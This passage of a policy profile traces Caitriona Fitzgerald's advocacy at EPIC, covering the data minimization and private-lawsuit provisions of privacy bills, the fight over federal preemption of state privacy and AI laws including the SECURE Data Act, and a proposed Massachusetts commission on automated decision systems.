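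The House bill bars companies from collecting more data than a product or service needs, according to GovTech's *Massachusetts House Approves Data Privacy Protections* (2026). It also bans the sale of precise location data, according to WBUR's *Mass. House unanimously passes data privacy bill* (2026). Smith (2026), in *House wades in on data privacy*, reported that consumers could sue large data collectors and that companies could sell some sensitive data with consent. Her comparison with the Senate's bill implies that the Senate was stricter on sales and weaker on lawsuits. If House and Senate negotiators kept the stricter rule on both issues, Massachusetts would come closer to the model bill than any state has so far.

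The conferees could continue after July 31, the traditional end of formal sessions, because new rules allow later votes on conference bills (Healy, 2026, *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore*). The law had still not been enacted in mid-October, when Suresh (2026), in *To maximize consumer protection*, urged lawmakers to include a private right of action. The ACLU of Massachusetts asks for the same provision while legislators settle the text in *Lawmakers should finish what they started*, an undated appeal that was still online in early December.

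### State laws or one national standard

In March 2023, after a sixth state passed a privacy law, Fitzgerald said that such laws "put all of the burden on consumers" and left business models unchanged (EPIC, *The Washington Post*, 2023). In April 2024, Congress was considering the American Privacy Rights Act, a successor to the ADPPA. She said that any federal law that overrides state laws should be stronger than they are, and suggested that this bill was not (EPIC, *Los Angeles Times*, 2024).

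Her support for the ADPPA two years earlier is consistent with that test, although "Grading on a Curve" had deducted points from any bill that overrode state law. In June 2022 few states had comprehensive laws, and the ADPPA's minimization rule went further than most of theirs. By late April 2024 Maryland's legislature had passed a similar rule, so a federal bill had more state privacy law to override.

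The most detailed case against her position comes from a think tank, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF). Fitzgerald and ITIF vice president Daniel Castro both testified at the House Administration Committee's February 2022 hearing on data privacy. Castro presented an estimate that, without a federal law, complying with other states' differing privacy laws could cost businesses $98 billion to $112 billion a year. Over ten years the total would exceed $1 trillion, with at least $200 billion of it falling on small businesses. He called for a national law that preempts state laws.

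The estimate was a projection made when only three states had comprehensive laws, and many of the later laws share a structure that makes each new one cheaper to follow. Complying with many state laws is still a real problem, especially for small companies. An online shop with customers in 23 states has to check whether it meets each law's size threshold, which data each law treats as sensitive, and what has changed since the last amendment. A small shop can't spread that work over millions of customers as a large company can.

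ITIF's *The State of Privacy* (2026) also recommends leaving data minimization and private lawsuits out of a national law. It argues that minimization limits innovation that benefits consumers, and that a private right of action exposes companies to large legal costs from meritless suits.

On cost, Fitzgerald argues that state rules can be both strong and similar. The second model bill reuses language from Connecticut and other states so that businesses face fewer conflicts. She also pointed out in 2022 that many companies already followed a minimization rule for their European customers. In the Law360 interview, she asked why companies that said they could support the ADPPA's framework federally could not accept it in a state. The obvious reply is that the federal version offered them relief from other states' laws in return, which no single state can offer.

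The bill leaves room for innovation by allowing companies to develop products with data from which they have removed people's identities. Fitzgerald added that data minimization improves security, since thieves cannot steal data that a company never collected.

The dispute over lawsuits is the hardest to resolve because the two sides already largely agree on how the lawsuits work. Fitzgerald told Congress that statutory damages are modest for one person but a powerful incentive in large cases. One of her examples was the federal law on video rental records, which sets damages at $2,500. If 100,000 customers sued together, a company would face $250 million in damages, regardless of their actual losses. Fitzgerald sees that threat as a deterrent, while businesses see it as a reason to settle even weak claims. The model bill's exemption protects small businesses from this pressure, but medium-sized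 companies would still face it.

In Fitzgerald's May 2026 letter on Vermont, EPIC warned that lobbyists would use the state's weak law to argue for a federal law that blocked stronger state laws. Backers of a Republican draft made a similar argument at a House hearing that June, calling the draft a commonsense extension of the nearly two dozen state laws already in place, according to Law360's *House Panel Spars Over Who Benefits From Draft Privacy Bill*. Opponents said the draft favored companies over consumers. Vermont's law was only one more example, and voting it down would have left the others in place.

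## Her present job and her work on AI laws

In August 2026 Fitzgerald was Deputy Director and Policy Director of EPIC. According to EPIC, she leads the development of its policy agenda and advises state and federal lawmakers on privacy, online platforms and AI. She has testified before Congress and dozens of state legislatures. She is also EPIC's press contact.

Her own record on AI is narrower than that description suggests. She has argued for a public inventory of the software that Massachusetts agencies use to make decisions, and against federal attempts to override state AI laws. Her colleagues have done most of EPIC's visible work on chatbots.

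### How EPIC divides the work

Alan Butler is Executive Director and President. Fitzgerald is one of two deputy directors. The other, John Davisson, is also Director of Enforcement. Four senior lawyers direct programs, according to EPIC:

- Sara Geoghegan: consumer privacy
- Megan Iorio: platform governance and accountability
- Calli Schroeder: AI and human rights
- Jeramie Scott: surveillance oversight

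Kara Williams, who helped draft the second model state privacy bill, is the EPIC lawyer who focuses on state privacy and AI policy. She joined as a law fellow after graduating in 2023 and has testified in many states on topics including chatbots and algorithmic discrimination, according to EPIC's *Kara Williams*.

No source shows a change in Fitzgerald's post since August. The earliest document found with both of her current titles is her May 4, 2026 article, *America needs a strong privacy law. The SECURE Data Act isn't it*. EPIC called her only "Deputy Director" in December 2025, but she may already have held the second title. Her testimony to Congress on June 3, 2026 also used only "Deputy Director", while EPIC's press release that day gave both titles.

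EPIC may have restored "Policy Director" to Fitzgerald's title when it gained a second deputy, since the longer titles make clear which deputy does what. Davisson was still director of litigation in December 2025, according to EPIC's *The Record* (2025). Fitzgerald had led EPIC's policy work since at least 2021, so her duties probably did not change.

### A commission on automated decisions in Massachusetts

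Fitzgerald testified before the Massachusetts Legislature on October 1, 2019, in favor of two matching bills, H.2701 and S.1876 (EPIC, 2019). The bills would have created a commission to study the state's automated decision systems, meaning software that makes or guides decisions about people. The commission would have surveyed every system in use, examined how agencies tested each one and whether it harmed some groups more than others, and published a report.

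Fitzgerald signed the written statement, EPIC (2019), with Marc Rotenberg and Ben Winters, then a fellow at EPIC. Much of it is about criminal justice "risk assessments", which estimate how likely a person is to commit another crime. These tools may consider age, family background and employment, so two people accused of the same crime can receive different bail decisions without being able to challenge the reason. EPIC had surveyed the states' use of these tools and found almost no public information from Massachusetts. This lack of information was a good argument for an inventory, though it could not show whether the state's systems were unfair.

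A commission can also achieve very little. New York City had set one up in 2018, and EPIC acknowledged that it was struggling because its mandate was vague and it had no power to examine the systems directly. The statement therefore asked Massachusetts for a stronger bill, with:

- a complete list of the state's systems in the public report
- access to source code, including code that private vendors wrote
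- open meetings and regular public comment
- a wider membership, with room for more scholars and technologists

EPIC also praised Idaho, which had regulated pretrial risk assessments directly. Idaho's law required the builders of these systems to disclose the data behind them, let defendants review how their scores were calculated, and barred vendors from citing trade secrecy to withhold this information. The law covers far fewer systems than a statewide inventory, but it gave defendants information they could use in court.

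The 2019 House bill died at the end of 2020, according to BillTrack50's *MA H2701*. A committee approved a similar bill in the next session, but it did not pass. In July 2023 Fitzgerald testified for a third version, H.64 and S.33, which EPIC also supported in its written *Testimony on MA H64/S33* (2023).

This time she also told legislators that agencies were spending millions of dollars on systems that "often simply don't work", according to Banker & Tradesman. The article cites an EPIC study of Washington, D.C., which found that computers were assigning children to schools and making decisions about police resources and medical care.

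Representative Jeffrey Rosario Turco asked how a computer system could be biased. Fitzgerald described research by Joy Buolamwini of MIT, who found that commercial facial software made more errors on Black faces, particularly women's, than on white ones. Fitzgerald then warned that an airport system could mistake a traveler for someone on a list. Buolamwini had tested how well software guessed a person's gender, not how well it matched a face to a list. Her research still fairly answered Turco's question, because it showed how software can work worse for people who are rare in its training data.

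Banker & Tradesman quotes no opponent of the commission. The committee produced a new draft, and the last recorded step was its referral to the House Committee on Ways and Means, according to the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act establishing a commission on automated decision-making by government*.

Barry Finegold, Fitzgerald's former employer, wrote his own AI bill that year with help from ChatGPT. It would have required chatbot companies to watermark their output and register with the attorney general. No source shows whether Fitzgerald took a position on it.

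She was also less prominent in EPIC's work on a similar bill in Washington State. SB 5116 would have required public reports on the state's automated systems and banned AI profiling that has significant legal effects. Her name is on EPIC's letter to the state Senate, but Winters testified on January 20, 2021, according to EPIC (2021).

### Federal limits on state AI laws

In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on the enforcement of state AI laws as part of a budget bill. On June 30 Senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz proposed a compromise that would have shortened the moratorium to five years and exempted laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI.

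EPIC (2025) pointed out that the exemption was weaker than it looked. A law against a harm that AI causes will usually burden AI more than other technologies. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects artists' voices from AI misuse, might therefore have failed the test, even though Blackburn had objected to the original moratorium partly to protect that law.

Fitzgerald said the repeated rewriting showed that members of Congress knew a sweeping ban "simply does not work", and she asked the Senate to remove it. In a separate statement, Butler called the five-year ban "a gift to Big Tech". The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework* (2025). However, federal officials had not given up on the idea.

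On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It directed the Justice Department to challenge them in court and the Commerce Department to seek to deny broadband funding to states whose laws it found too onerous, according to EPIC's *Executive Order Outlines Concepts of Plan for AI Regulation* (2025).

Trump argued that 50 sets of rules slow AI companies down and help China catch up, The Independent reported. Americans for Prosperity's coalition letter, *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), asked Congress to override only certain state AI laws, and only temporarily, so that companies would have one predictable standard while lawmakers worked on a lasting one.

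The order did not seek to override state laws on child safety or on how state governments buy and use AI, so it probably would not have affected the Massachusetts commission that Fitzgerald had supported.

Fitzgerald replied that Congress could set a national standard "without taking away state authority". She said federal law could provide a floor that states could add to as new risks appeared. But a floor wouldn't solve the problem companies complain about, because they would still have to follow every stricter state law.

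She gave a fuller answer the following June, in her testimony on a federal privacy bill. She argued that if Congress set a standard higher than existing state laws, companies that met it would also meet the state laws, and states would have little reason to pass more until technology changed. This is more plausible for slow-moving subjects than for AI, which changes so quickly that states would often have a reason to legislate. Fitzgerald would consider that a good reason to preserve states' power, though companies would still see the additional state laws as a problem.

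The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which favors federal preemption, observed that lawsuits can challenge only one state law at a time. In March 2026 the White House published a framework that asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". Butler, not Fitzgerald, gave EPIC's response to the framework in *White House AI Framework Protects AI Companies, Not People* (2026). That June Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would allow preemption for three years, according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026). No statement by Fitzgerald on that draft has turned up.

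### The SECURE Data Act

Fitzgerald's most detailed recent work is on the SECURE Data Act (H.R. 8413), a privacy bill that could also override state AI laws. Representative John Joyce, a Pennsylvania Republican, sponsored the bill, which would let people see, correct and delete their data and opt out of some uses. Companies could still collect whatever is reasonably necessary for purposes they have disclosed, an approach Fitzgerald had opposed in the states.

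The bill would block any state law that "relates to" its provisions. In her May article, Fitzgerald listed dozens of laws that she said this would eliminate. Two of them, Colorado's AI Act and California's regulations on automated decision-making technology, concern automated decisions. The bill defines profiling, so a company could argue that state rules on automated decisions relate to the same subject.

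The courts might not agree in every case. The Supreme Court has called such wording "deliberately expansive", but has also cautioned that it might not reach state laws with only a remote effect on the federal subject. In May Fitzgerald wrote that the laws on her list "would be preempted". She attached a similar list to her June 3 statement to a House subcommittee, *Testimony of Caitriona Fitzgerald* (2026), but described it more accurately as laws that EPIC believed "could be" preempted.

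She told the subcommittee that the bill was worse than no federal privacy law. One of her examples was a children's soccer league that publishes its schedule only in an app. A parent who doesn't want the company to train AI on their data must accept the terms or keep the child out of the league. She also objected that the bill did not require companies to assess whether their use of data did more harm than good, although 19 of the 22 state privacy laws did. Regulators would have to give a company 45 days to fix a violation before they could act, and individuals could not sue.

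EPIC had supported the ADPPA and the American Privacy Rights Act even though both bills would have limited state law. Fitzgerald said EPIC did so because their rules were "largely stronger" than those of the states. She had described the second bill less favorably in April 2024.

Supporters of the bill wanted a uniform rule. State privacy laws had left companies with inconsistent duties and consumers with uneven protection, according to the Reason Foundation's *The SECURE Data Act presents a uniform federal framework for digital privacy* (2026). Supporters also said the bill followed a model that had succeeded in both Republican and Democratic states. "But it hasn't been successful for the people in those states," Fitzgerald replied at the hearing, according to EPIC (2026).

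She argued that technology companies had drafted the model for these laws and lobbied for it. This explains how the laws spread but doesn't show that they work badly. Her better evidence came from Connecticut's attorney general, who enforces one of these laws and called its limit on data collection an "exploitable standard".

Several Democrats on the subcommittee agreed with Fitzgerald about the bill, but not all of them opposed preemption itself. Representative Kim Schrier said that she understood its importance and that a weak national standard was useless. Schrier's position is close to EPIC's on the two earlier bills, which was that Congress may override state laws if it offers people something better.

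### Chatbot bills

EPIC's main proposal on chatbots is a model bill by Winters, Williams and Bouffard (2026), *People-First Chatbot Bill*. Winters had by then moved to the Consumer Federation of America, and Brendan Bouffard is a lawyer at Fairplay, a children's advocacy group. Fitzgerald is not an author. As head of policy, she may well have reviewed the bill, but no source describes any involvement.

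In March 2026 Williams testified for S.B. 827, a Maryland bill based on the proposal. It would require companies to limit chatbots' use of personal data, assess and reduce risks, and regularly remind users that they are not talking to a human (EPIC, 2026). In May she supported Illinois's H.B. 5044, which would treat chatbots as products and let courts hold providers strictly liable (liable for harm even without proof of carelessness) (EPIC, 2026).

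According to EPIC (2026), Representatives Valerie Foushee and Greg Casar introduced a federal version of the proposal on July 9. In October, another of Fitzgerald's colleagues, Mayu Tobin-Miyaji, testified before the New York City Council on a group of AI bills. No testimony or public statement by Fitzgerald on a chatbot bill was found.

### Awards and outside roles

Fitzgerald was a 2023 Wasserstein Fellow at Harvard Law School. According to EPIC, the fellowship recognizes lawyers who have distinguished themselves in public interest work and can advise students considering similar careers.

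She also received the 2024 Information Policy Award from Public Knowledge, a non-profit that works on communications and technology policy. It is one of the group's annual awards for advancing the public interest in intellectual property, information policy and internet protocol.

Fitzgerald is a member of the Council on Responsible Social Media, which the political reform group Issue One set up to address social media's harms to children, communities and national security. Her EPIC biography is the only source found for the Public Knowledge award and the council membership. It does not give the reason for the award or the date she joined the council.
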